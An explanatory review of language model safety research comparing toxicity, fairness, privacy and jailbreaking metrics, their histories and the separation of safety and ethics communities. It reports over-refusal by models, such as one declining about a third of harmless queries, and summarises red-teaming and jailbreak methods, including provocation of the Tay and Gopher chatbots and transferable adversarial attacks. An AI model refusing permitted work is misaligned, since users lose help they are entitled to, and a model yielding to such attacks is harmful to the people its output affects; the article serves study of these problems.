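# How Toxicity, Fairness, Privacy and Jailbreaking Research Relate in Language Model Safety

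## What do toxicity, fairness, privacy and jailbreaking research each measure?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and four areas of research deal with the harm their output can do. Toxicity research is about rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive content. Fairness research is about models that treat or portray social groups differently. Privacy research is about personal information that a model reveals, especially from its training text. Jailbreaking research is about inputs that people write to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

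The areas overlap. For example, a slur is toxic and also demeans a group. But researchers in each area use different metrics, which measure different kinds of properties. A rough picture of how developers make a chat model helps explain why.

### From pretraining to refusals

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It picks up grammar and facts, along with whatever else the text contains. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined the web text used to train GPT-2, an early model, and an open copy of that text, and found a significant amount of offensive and unreliable material. Web text also contains names, phone numbers and email addresses. A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including abuse.

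In preference training, people or another model compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Refusal training uses similar methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. The two are often done together, and they give the model what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out. Many companies also add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs.

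Refusal training can lead to over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill" a frozen process because it treats the question as one about violence. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured both safety and over-refusal in 121 models. Claude 3.5, by then an old model, scored 99.3 out of 100 for safe behaviour but refused about one in three harmless queries. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on many safety tests, so a refusal rate means little without a count of mistaken refusals.

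### Toxicity: a score for one piece of text

Toxicity researchers have to score more text than people can read, so for most of the past decade they have used Perspective API, a free classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably leave the conversation.

Write $s(y)$ for the score of an output $y$. The simplest measure is the share of $N$ outputs that reach a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.5:

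$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,s(y_i) \ge \tau\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this share as 4.2% in a replication with GPT-2.

An average like that can hide a rare but vile output. Gehman and colleagues therefore drew $k = 25$ continuations for each of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and recorded the worst one. Averaged over prompts $x$, this gives the expected maximum toxicity:

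$$\mathrm{EMT}_k = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} s(y_j)\Big]$$

They also reported how often at least one of the 25 reached 0.5. For GPT-2 on non-toxic openings, the expected maximum was 0.51 and the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 48%. Much of the gap between these figures and 4.2% comes from measuring 25 outputs together. If every output had an independent 4.2% chance of being toxic, a batch of 25 would contain a toxic one about 66% of the time. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures need not match exactly. As *Aya Model* (2024) points out, both batch measures rise with $k$, so models can be compared fairly only at the same $k$.

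Newer models are less toxic to begin with, though the prompt still matters a great deal. Across all the models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), toxic prompts drew toxic responses with high probability. That study uses "toxicity probability" for an average score, whereas Gehman and colleagues used it for the chance of at least one toxic output, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

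Toxicity is the only one of the four properties that a reader can usually see in a single output with no other information, though context sometimes changes the judgment. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They should all be killed", which looks like a threat until one reads the sentence before it, about faulty computer experiments. Jigsaw's Perspective tool scores text without the surrounding conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and lists further problems, including that Jigsaw retrained it without notice. When researchers rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run only until December 31, 2026, after which nobody will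 be able to reproduce the old scores.

### Fairness: a difference between groups

Most fairness work on language models uses some version of group fairness, the requirement that a system's outcomes do not differ systematically between social groups. Suppose the outcome is a yes or a no, such as an invitation to an interview. Write $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a yes and $G$ for a person's group. The basic quantity is the largest gap in the rate of yeses between any two groups:

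$$\Delta = \max_{g,\,g'} \big|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g')\,\big|$$

A system is fair in this sense if the gap stays below some small tolerance $\epsilon$. In the general definition in the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), accuracy or the rate of false alarms can replace the yes rate, and the survey calls this choice subjective and dependent on context. One common variant, equal opportunity, compares only the people who merit a yes. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) writes this by adding the condition $Y = 1$, where $Y$ is the true answer, to both probabilities. The two versions can disagree when groups differ in the share of members who merit a yes.

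Job screening shows why fairness is hard to judge from single outputs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for every applicant in 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and to only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models favoured White-sounding names significantly, and several leaned the other way, by as much as 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Reading the answers one at a time would not reveal either gap, because each answer is only a "yes" or "no".

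Rauh and colleagues call this a distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs, and contrast it with an instance harm, which a single output does by itself. In their example, the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless alone, but a model does distributional harm if it makes nearly every doctor a man.

Fairness researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for example through a stereotype. Openly stated stereotypes are the part of fairness research closest to toxicity, because they are visible in a single output. The gap formula suits allocational harm much better than representational harm, because a stereotype is seldom a yes-or-no outcome.

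### Privacy: a match with the training data

Models retain some pieces of their training data and can reproduce them, a tendency known as memorisation. Recovering such pieces by querying the model is extraction. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give a definition that a tester can apply directly. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a beginning $p$ and an ending $s$. If the model, prompted with $p$, produces exactly $s$ as it picks the likeliest token at each step, then $s$ is extractable. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". A model that receives the first four words and answers with the right digits has leaked the number. Over $N$ such passages the measure is

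$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,f(p_i) = s_i\,]$$

where $f(p_i)$ is the model's continuation. For a privacy test the passages would be private records.

Carlini and colleagues used this method to show that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The figure depends heavily on how much training text the tester already has. In a sample chosen to include many repeated passages, the model completed 33% of the passages when given the first 50 tokens and 65% when given the first 450. An outsider who has never seen the training set is in a much weaker position, and also cannot confirm a leak without access to the data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) therefore distinguishes discoverable memorisation, which a tester finds by prompting with real training text, from extractable memorisation,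 which an adversary could extract without that text.

A model can also complete a passage correctly by guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) account for this by running the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data, which the model cannot have memorised. They count text as memorised only if the model reproduces it with a probability too high for that baseline to explain. The correction matters for short passages. On Wikipedia, one model reproduced unseen endings of ten tokens about 24% as often as endings from its training data. Memorisation is easier to distinguish from guessing in longer text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), a model reproduced more than 5% of the emails from the energy company Enron that it had trained on, but fewer than 1% of unseen emails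 under the same settings.

Whether an output leaks data depends on where its content came from. A phone number in an answer is a leak if it came from someone's file but harmless if the model made it up, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone. Leaks can also involve data from outside the training set. Companies often put documents into a model's context, the text in front of it during a conversation, and the model may pass their contents to the wrong person. Testers look for these leaks in the model's behaviour, since there is nothing to extract from the training set. Deniz and colleagues, for example, combine tests for memorised email addresses with tests of whether a model declines to disclose bank details. Developers address memorisation with methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the model, and machine unlearning, which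 tries to remove the effect of chosen data after training.

### Jailbreaking: a search for the input that works

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a forbidden behaviour $b$ and a list of attempts $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, b\big)$$

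The function $c$ is a judge, either a person or a program, that returns 1 if the output shows the forbidden behaviour and 0 if it does not. The rate is only as reliable as the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to one judge and 2.7% according to another.

The formula looks like the one for toxicity, a plain average over attempts. What defenders worry about, though, is the worst case. An attacker who fails with one wording will try a second and needs only one that works. For a given request, the question is whether any attack in the attacker's repertoire $A$ succeeds:

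$$\max_{a \in A}\; c\big(f(a),\, b\big)$$

Most jailbreaking attacks come in many variants, and papers tend to report only one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, across two families of attack and three models, the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single variant. Expected maximum toxicity also measures a worst case, but a milder one, because its 25 outputs are sampled at random from a fixed prompt, whereas in jailbreaking a person chooses the input to make the model fail.

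Jailbreaking also differs from the other areas in that it is a way harm can come about rather than a particular kind of harm. HarmBench, the test set of Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 forbidden behaviours, ranging from help with chemical weapons and cybercrime to harassment. For the hundred that ask for copyrighted text, the judge checks whether the model reproduces the original, which is very close to a memorisation test. A successful jailbreak may therefore produce toxic text, leaked data or something no toxicity or privacy test covers. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) accordingly groups social bias, privacy and toxicity under "value misalignment" and covers jailbreaking in a separate chapter on robustness to attack.

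### One hiring assistant, four tests

Suppose a company uses a chat model to screen job applications. All the numbers in this example are invented. The assistant reads 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and the applicants are equally qualified: all 200 could do the job. It recommends 60 people from group A and 45 from group B. The gap is

$$\Delta = 0.60 - 0.45 = 0.15$$

Because everyone qualifies, the plain gap and the equal-opportunity gap are the same. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, which also fails the "80% rule", which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives as a minimum ratio of 0.8. But each of the 95 rejections comes with a short, courteous explanation, and the toxicity rate is zero.

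With only 200 applicants, the gap is uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.29, which is one reason Gao and colleagues used tens of thousands of pairs. The gaps they measured were also much smaller than 0.15. Bias in resume screening is still a real concern. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models did not reliably decline to rank equally qualified candidates, and picked people from different groups at different rates. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

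To test the same assistant for toxicity, a researcher would have it write 25 rejection letters for each applicant and score the most toxic one. Some of the applications should contain rude language, because models tend to respond rudely to it.

A privacy researcher would first ask what data the assistant has had access to. If the company had trained it further on 1,000 old applications, the researcher would give it the opening of each one and count how often it filled in the right address or phone number. Twelve correct completions would be a rate of 1.2%, which the researcher would compare with the rate on applications the assistant had never seen. In a separate test, the researcher would put several current applications in the context, ask about one person, and check the answer for details of the others.

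A jailbreaking researcher would start from the list of things the company forbids, such as disclosing another applicant's file or ranking people by ethnicity, and try to make the assistant do them. If 15 of 500 attempts succeeded, the attack success rate would be 3%. If each attempt independently had that 3% chance, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher should also count over-refusals, where the assistant fails at its job without saying anything harmful, for example by declining to summarise a nurse's application because it mentions work with drug users.

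None of these three tests would detect the gap of 0.15. A company that ran all of them but didn't compare the groups would have an assistant that avoids toxic language, protects private information and is fairly robust to jailbreaks, but passes over qualified people from group B.

### Who is at the keyboard, and who is exposed

The hiring case also shows that the appropriate test depends on who is using the system. Deniz and colleagues distinguish benign use from attack. The recruiter is an ordinary user who isn't trying to make the assistant misbehave, so the relevant test uses typical inputs and measures how often the assistant fails. A hostile user is trying to cause a failure, so a test has to specify what that person knows and how many attempts they get. This could be a recruiter who wants gossip from a confidential file, or an applicant who writes an application to manipulate the assistant.

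Failures can also harm third parties, whose data or reputation is at stake even if they never use the system. Rauh and colleagues note that an output can harm the people it describes whether or not they read it. A qualified applicant from group B is in this position, and so is someone who applied five years ago and does not know that the company trained a model on the files. Neither can report the failure because neither sees the output. Testers have to look for such harm deliberately, using group labels for the first applicant and the old records for the second.

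A single incident can involve more than one of these people, for example when a hostile user extracts a third party's address. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, rarely reproduced memorised code in normal use, and did so mostly when the user's own code closely resembled the training text.

| Area | Who bears the harm | Does the test assume an adversary? | Unit of measurement |
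|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The reader, or the person or group under attack in the text | Usually not | Share of outputs above a score threshold, or expected worst score in *k* outputs |
| Fairness | Members of the disfavoured group, often third parties | No | Largest gap in outcome rates between groups |
| Privacy | The person whose data leaks | Often, though ordinary use can also cause leaks | Share of known records that the model reproduces |
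| Jailbreaking | Depends on the forbidden request: a user, a third party or the public | Yes | Share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour |

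## How did four separate research agendas form?

The four research agendas have different origins. Fairness research on language grew out of work on automated decisions about people, and toxicity research grew out of the moderation of online comments. Privacy research came from computer security. Jailbreaking research grew out of attacks on image classifiers, which began years before chatbots could refuse requests. Most of the founding studies examined models that are now far out of date, so their figures are useful as history but not as estimates for current systems.

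### Fairness: from word vectors to a conference

By the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers were already studying unfair classifiers, such as programs that sort people into likely and unlikely reoffenders. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) asked a similar question about language by studying word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) learned from the words that appear near it. Embeddings don't sort people, but much language software of the time used them as a kind of dictionary.

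Vectors for related words lie close together, and the difference between two vectors often reflects how the words are related. In an embedding trained on Google News articles, the difference between "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen" and the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". To see how common stereotyped pairs were, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten American crowd workers. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the analogies, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". At least half judged 72 to be appropriate, such as "sister" and "brother".

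The team then combined ten word pairs like "she" and "he" into a single gender direction $g$, and measured how far supposedly neutral words leaned along it. In its simplest form, for a set $N$ of neutral words, the measure is

$$\mathrm{DirectBias} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|$$

A word that leans toward neither gender contributes 0 to the average, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations. Random directions in this 300-dimensional embedding would give about 0.05, so the average lean was moderately above chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender component from each neutral word and reported that this reduced bias while keeping the embedding useful. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained after this kind of correction, because words with the same stereotype, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", were still close together in the embedding.

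A search engine that uses word embeddings can deprive someone of an opportunity because of a stereotype in the data. Suppose two students' web pages differ only in the names Mary and John. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, a search for a computer science student will rank John's page higher.

Fairness researchers got their own conference in February 2018, at New York University's law school. The organisers expected more than 450 people and described the event as a successor to workshops that had run for over four years (ACM FAccT, 2018). The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency), after the 2020 meeting, according to a historical note by ACM FAccT. Many of the first committee chairs were law professors, as the blog post *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*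 points out. Fairness research was still close to privacy research, and the first keynote speaker, Latanya Sweeney, had worked on both the re-identification of anonymous medical records and racial bias in online advertising.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at FAccT. They argued that ever larger language models did serious environmental harm and absorbed the views of people overrepresented on the web. The paper made large language models a central concern of the fairness community, partly because Gebru had left Google in a dispute over it. Silva and Oduro (2026) write in *Whose Safety?* that Google fired Gebru over the paper, but Google described her departure as a resignation.

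### Toxicity: from human comments to machine text

Jigsaw built its Perspective classifier to help moderate comments written by people, because websites receive more of them than moderators can read. Security-minded researchers soon tested the tool as they would any other filter, and in 2017 Hossein Hosseini and colleagues showed that an attacker could get abusive comments past it.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and took it down within a day after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". By today's categories, the incident was a toxicity failure caused by something close to a jailbreak.

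In 2020, Gehman and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could produce toxic text without an attacker, even from harmless sentence openings. Researchers in natural language processing could then study toxicity as a model's default behaviour, using a fixed set of prompts and an automatic score. This made toxicity much easier to measure, but it also drew attention away from the deliberate provocation that had led to Tay's shutdown.

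### Privacy: a security problem

Computer security researchers usually assume an adversary and ask exactly what it can learn. Cryptographers proposed differential privacy in 2006, and by 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues had adapted it to training neural networks.

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models memorize secrets in their training data. They planted random sequences in the data, trained a model on it, and measured how much more probable the model rated those sequences than similar ones it had never seen. They found that models memorized even sequences that appeared only rarely, and they extracted credit card and Social Security numbers from a model trained on real emails.

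Extracting a planted secret shows that a model can leak its training data, but not that any public model does. In 2021 Carlini and a larger team tested GPT-2 by generating a large amount of text and picking out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. About 600 came word for word from the training data, and some of these contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Both studies appeared at USENIX Security, a long-established computer security conference, and they made a verbatim match with a known record the standard of evidence for the area.

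### A shared list of risks

In the winter of 2021–22, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two papers that considered the risks together. Amelia Glaese and Geoffrey Irving contributed to both.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas and proposes a mechanism for each. Toxic language and discrimination share an area because both arise when a model accurately reproduces what people write, including the unjust parts. Leaks of private data belong to "information hazards", which arise when a model predicts private or dangerous information that it has seen in training or can infer. "Malicious uses" arise from a person who intends harm. The remaining areas are misinformation, harms from human-like conversation, and broad economic and environmental effects.

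Sorting risks by cause helped in finding remedies. Biased text and private records both enter through the training data, so filtering that data carefully could reduce several risks at once. But Weidinger and colleagues cited studies in which methods for reducing toxic output introduced bias against marginalised groups, and they noted that checking for stereotypes may require developers to collect more personal data about minorities. They therefore wanted developers to address the risks together, and DeepMind repeated in its public summary the warning that focusing too narrowly on one risk can make others worse.

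None of the 21 risks is an attack on a model's safety training. The conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), recommended limiting and monitoring access as a key defence against malicious use. This made sense when most language models would attempt almost anything a user typed. Users had few refusals to get around, so the main question was who should have access.

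The taxonomy came from workshops at DeepMind and a literature review. It labels each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" but does not estimate how often it occurs. The 2022 version classed leaks of private data as observed and help with malicious code as anticipated. It left out risks from much more capable future systems, referring readers to the AI safety literature for those.

Other researchers used the map widely. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) used it to sort the concerns that language researchers raise in their own papers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, took it as the starting point for its own classification, partly because it was among the most cited. Although the map gave researchers a shared list of risks, it did not give them a shared way to test for those risks.

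### One chatbot, several tests

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) came closer to a shared test. It targeted a chatbot version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The chatbot's polite behavior came from a hand-written prompt rather than refusal training.

In this method, one language model writes test questions, the chatbot answers them, and a classifier or text search flags the bad answers. To look for another harm, the team changed the questions, how it flagged answers, or both.

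| What the team looked for | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 500,000 | 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%) |
| Copied training text | The same 500,000 | 1,709 replies with 13 consecutive words from the training data |
| Phone numbers | 100,000 | 3,206 replies with a number; 479 different numbers were in the training data |
| Email addresses | 100,000 | 11,683 replies with an address; 749 different addresses were in the training data |
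| Social Security numbers | 100,000 | 1,006 replies with a number; 32 different numbers were in the training data, of which 31 looked fake |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Question templates, filled in with thousands of group names | Large differences in how often replies were offensive |

The 3.7% rate of offensive replies came from mostly innocent questions. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke offence, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but by then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The failure rate therefore depended heavily on how hard the tester searched for failures, as it does in jailbreaking.

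Some of the copied text was harmless, such as lines by Emily Dickinson. In 821 of the 1,709 cases, the copied words had occurred only once in the training data, so appearing rarely did little to prevent text from being copied. About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines and similar services. The chatbot sometimes gave out a suicide hotline in the wrong context, or gave a hospital's number as its own, which could send useless calls to busy services.

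The results on groups were less predictable. The chatbot was often offensive about white men and other majority groups, and favourable about Jains and Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues suspected that the prompt made the chatbot prefer minority groups whose values matched it. If they were right, an instruction meant to make the chatbot more polite had also made it treat groups less equally. The classifier may have been biased too, so they recommended manually reviewing any group that the method flagged.

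One failure involved toxicity, fairness and privacy. The chatbot told a joke at the expense of dyslexic people, which is offensive and demeans a group. The joke also occurred 546 times in the training data, so the chatbot had probably memorised it. Deleting those copies before training might have reduced all three problems. Perez and colleagues suggested repairs of this kind but did not report how a repair for one risk affected the others. Their study shows that one team could look for several harms with one method, but it does not show how the harms interact.

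Current assistants go through refusal training, which this chatbot lacked, and the figures in the table are no guide to how they behave.

### Jailbreaking: refusals become a target

Attacks on machine learning models are older than chatbots. Around 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier could mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice. Other classifiers often mislabeled the altered image too. By 2019 researchers had found near-nonsense strings that led language models to produce offensive text. The models had not been trained to refuse requests, so these strings were not jailbreaks in the present sense.

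OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The chatbot refused many harmful requests, but within days users were posting prompts that made it comply. Attackers could see from the refusals what they had to bypass, and researchers could simply count an attack as successful if the model complied with a request it normally refused.

Academic papers followed in 2023. *Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can set those goals against each other. Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, applied the methods of the earlier attack research to chat models.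 Their method found attacks automatically on open models, and many also worked on commercial chatbots. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, had led both of the early memorisation studies.

### Why did the areas specialise?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) links the divide between AI safety and AI ethics to different methods, institutional homes and intellectual origins. Funders, laws and the introduction of models that refuse requests may also help explain how the four areas grew apart. The dates support some of these explanations better than others.

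Refusals explain why jailbreaking became its own area in 2023, but they came too late to explain most of the separation. Fairness, toxicity and privacy all had their own metrics before ChatGPT existed. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and searched for fairness, privacy and adversarial robustness as three topics. The separate search terms show that the topics were distinct, though they don't prove that the researchers were separate.

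Separate publication venues best explain why privacy research formed its own agenda, because USENIX Security existed long before language models could leak data. Venues explain fairness less well. Bolukbasi and colleagues published at a general machine learning conference two years before FAccT began, so FAccT provided a venue for research that was already under way. Toxicity and fairness research shared venues from early on. Gehman and colleagues' paper appeared in the same 2020 conference volume as a study by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues on biased sentiment in language models.

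Law shaped fairness research. American courts have recognised since 1971 that a hiring practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, and Bolukbasi and colleagues cited work that based a definition of fairness on legal traditions. In the other areas, research tended to come before regulation. Abadi and colleagues published their private training method two years before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. The EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, dates from 2024, a year after the first wave of jailbreaking papers.

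Funding is the weakest explanation for the separation. Roytburg and Miller stress the influence on AI safety of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Silva and Oduro describe overlapping networks of funders. But Ethan Perez, who led the study of the Gopher chatbot, thanked both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Industry was involved on the ethics side too. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports that researchers affiliated with FAccT wanted the conference to be more open about its relationships with companies.

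Differing standards of evidence are the explanation for the separate agendas that best fits the dates. Each area had its own standard from its founding papers onwards, such as a gap between groups in fairness or a single successful attack in jailbreaking. A specialist in one kind of evidence had little reason to learn the others. Still, Perez and colleagues applied three of these standards to one chatbot, so the differences made specialisation convenient but not necessary.

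The labels have also changed. In 2020, Juric and colleagues counted fairness and privacy as parts of technical AI safety. In 2026, Silva and Oduro defined discrimination and loss of privacy as matters of AI ethics, and reserved "AI safety" for problems such as misuse, misalignment and loss of control in highly capable systems. These are only two teams' definitions and may not reflect general usage. The narrower definition covers the part of the field that has grown fastest since 2020, which includes jailbreaking but not fairness or most privacy work.

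## How separate are the research communities now?

Publication records are better evidence of separation than the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics", because researchers with different labels can still work closely together. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom, and Silva and Oduro examined what the papers contain. Both teams found a divide between safety and ethics, though some of their most striking figures make it look larger than it is. Neither team measured the separation among toxicity, fairness, privacy and jailbreaking research.

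### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues. These were four general machine learning and AI conferences, five natural language processing venues, the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and SaTML, a small conference on secure machine learning. The researchers kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then classified as mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The model's filter mattered because the keywords alone let in about half of a sample of unrelated papers. Two human annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

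Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. They scored authors the same way, based on all their papers. To map collaboration, they took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together. They reported that 83.1% of these links joined authors on the same side, and described those links as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

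That description is hard to square with another of their results, that 51% of these authors were mixed. If 83.1% of collaborations involved only specialists, the mixed half of the authors would have taken part in at most 16.9% of them. The published figures point to a different explanation. Among collaborations that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Suppose the count had only two sides, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of links within safety, within ethics and across the line. Then $c = 1 - 0.831 = 0.169$, and

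$$a = \frac{0.735}{0.265} \times 0.169 \approx 0.469, \qquad b = \frac{0.682}{0.318} \times 0.169 \approx 0.362$$

These two shares add up to 0.831, the published total, so the calculation almost certainly assigned every mixed author to either safety or ethics. Otherwise it would have found no links between the two groups, because a pure safety author has no papers with an ethics keyword and so cannot have written one with a pure ethics author, whose papers never have a safety keyword. The 83.1% therefore means that collaborators usually lean toward the same field, and many of them have worked in both.

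The 51% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The safety list includes general terms such as "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness researcher could be classed as mixed for using one of them in a single abstract.

With these proportions, about half of all links would fall within one area if authors were paired at random. Co-authors would match more often than that even if they ignored area when choosing collaborators, because they share papers and the papers determine their scores. Suppose every author has exactly two papers, with different co-authors on each, and a coin toss decides each paper's area. Each author of a given paper then leans towards that paper's area with probability 3/4, if another coin toss settles ties. Two co-authors therefore lean the same way with probability $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 0.625$. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling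 the labels among authors, which removes this built-in similarity and so cannot correct for it. The observed 83.1% is still well above 62.5%, so some of the separation is probably real.

In a second network, which avoids this problem, each point is a paper with its own score, and a link joins two papers that share an author. Of these links, 28.8% crossed between safety and ethics, compared with about 48% if authors had ignored the divide. More than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. By this measure, authors clearly prefer their own side, but they still cross about three-fifths as often as they would by chance, so the two communities are far from isolated.

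Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors, where one step is one co-authorship. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-community pairs and the average for same-community pairs was no longer statistically significant.

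The 21.5% expected by chance may be too high. Shuffling labels does not change the network, so the expected value should equal the average over all pairs in the comparison, which is about 18.5% for the pure safety and pure ethics authors. The higher figure would make sense if the shuffle also included mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more connections. If so, the gap between observed and expected is closer to two percentage points than to five.

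The weakest claim is Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that contact between safety and ethics research relies on a small elite. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general pattern of co-authorship at these conferences, where a few prolific people connect everybody, and only about five percentage points are specific to the divide.

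The same is true of how easily the connections break. After the 50 best-connected authors were removed, the top 1% carried only 13.2% of the paths, but they carried almost the same share, 14.1%, with shuffled labels. In the abstract of their July 2026 published version, Roytburg and Miller credit 5% of papers with more than 85% of the bridging connections. The closest result in their tables is for authors, not papers. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the paths, compared with 86.4% with shuffled labels. Their remedies, which include joint conference tracks and shared benchmarks, may still be good ideas, but the network figures do not show that the fields are unusually fragile.

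### What the two sides publish

Silva and Oduro tested whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They expected that it does not, and stated in advance which results would count against this. They collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven were machine learning or language conferences, and the other three were FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a conference on equity and access. They used a language model to classify each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second round removed papers for which ethics or safety was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

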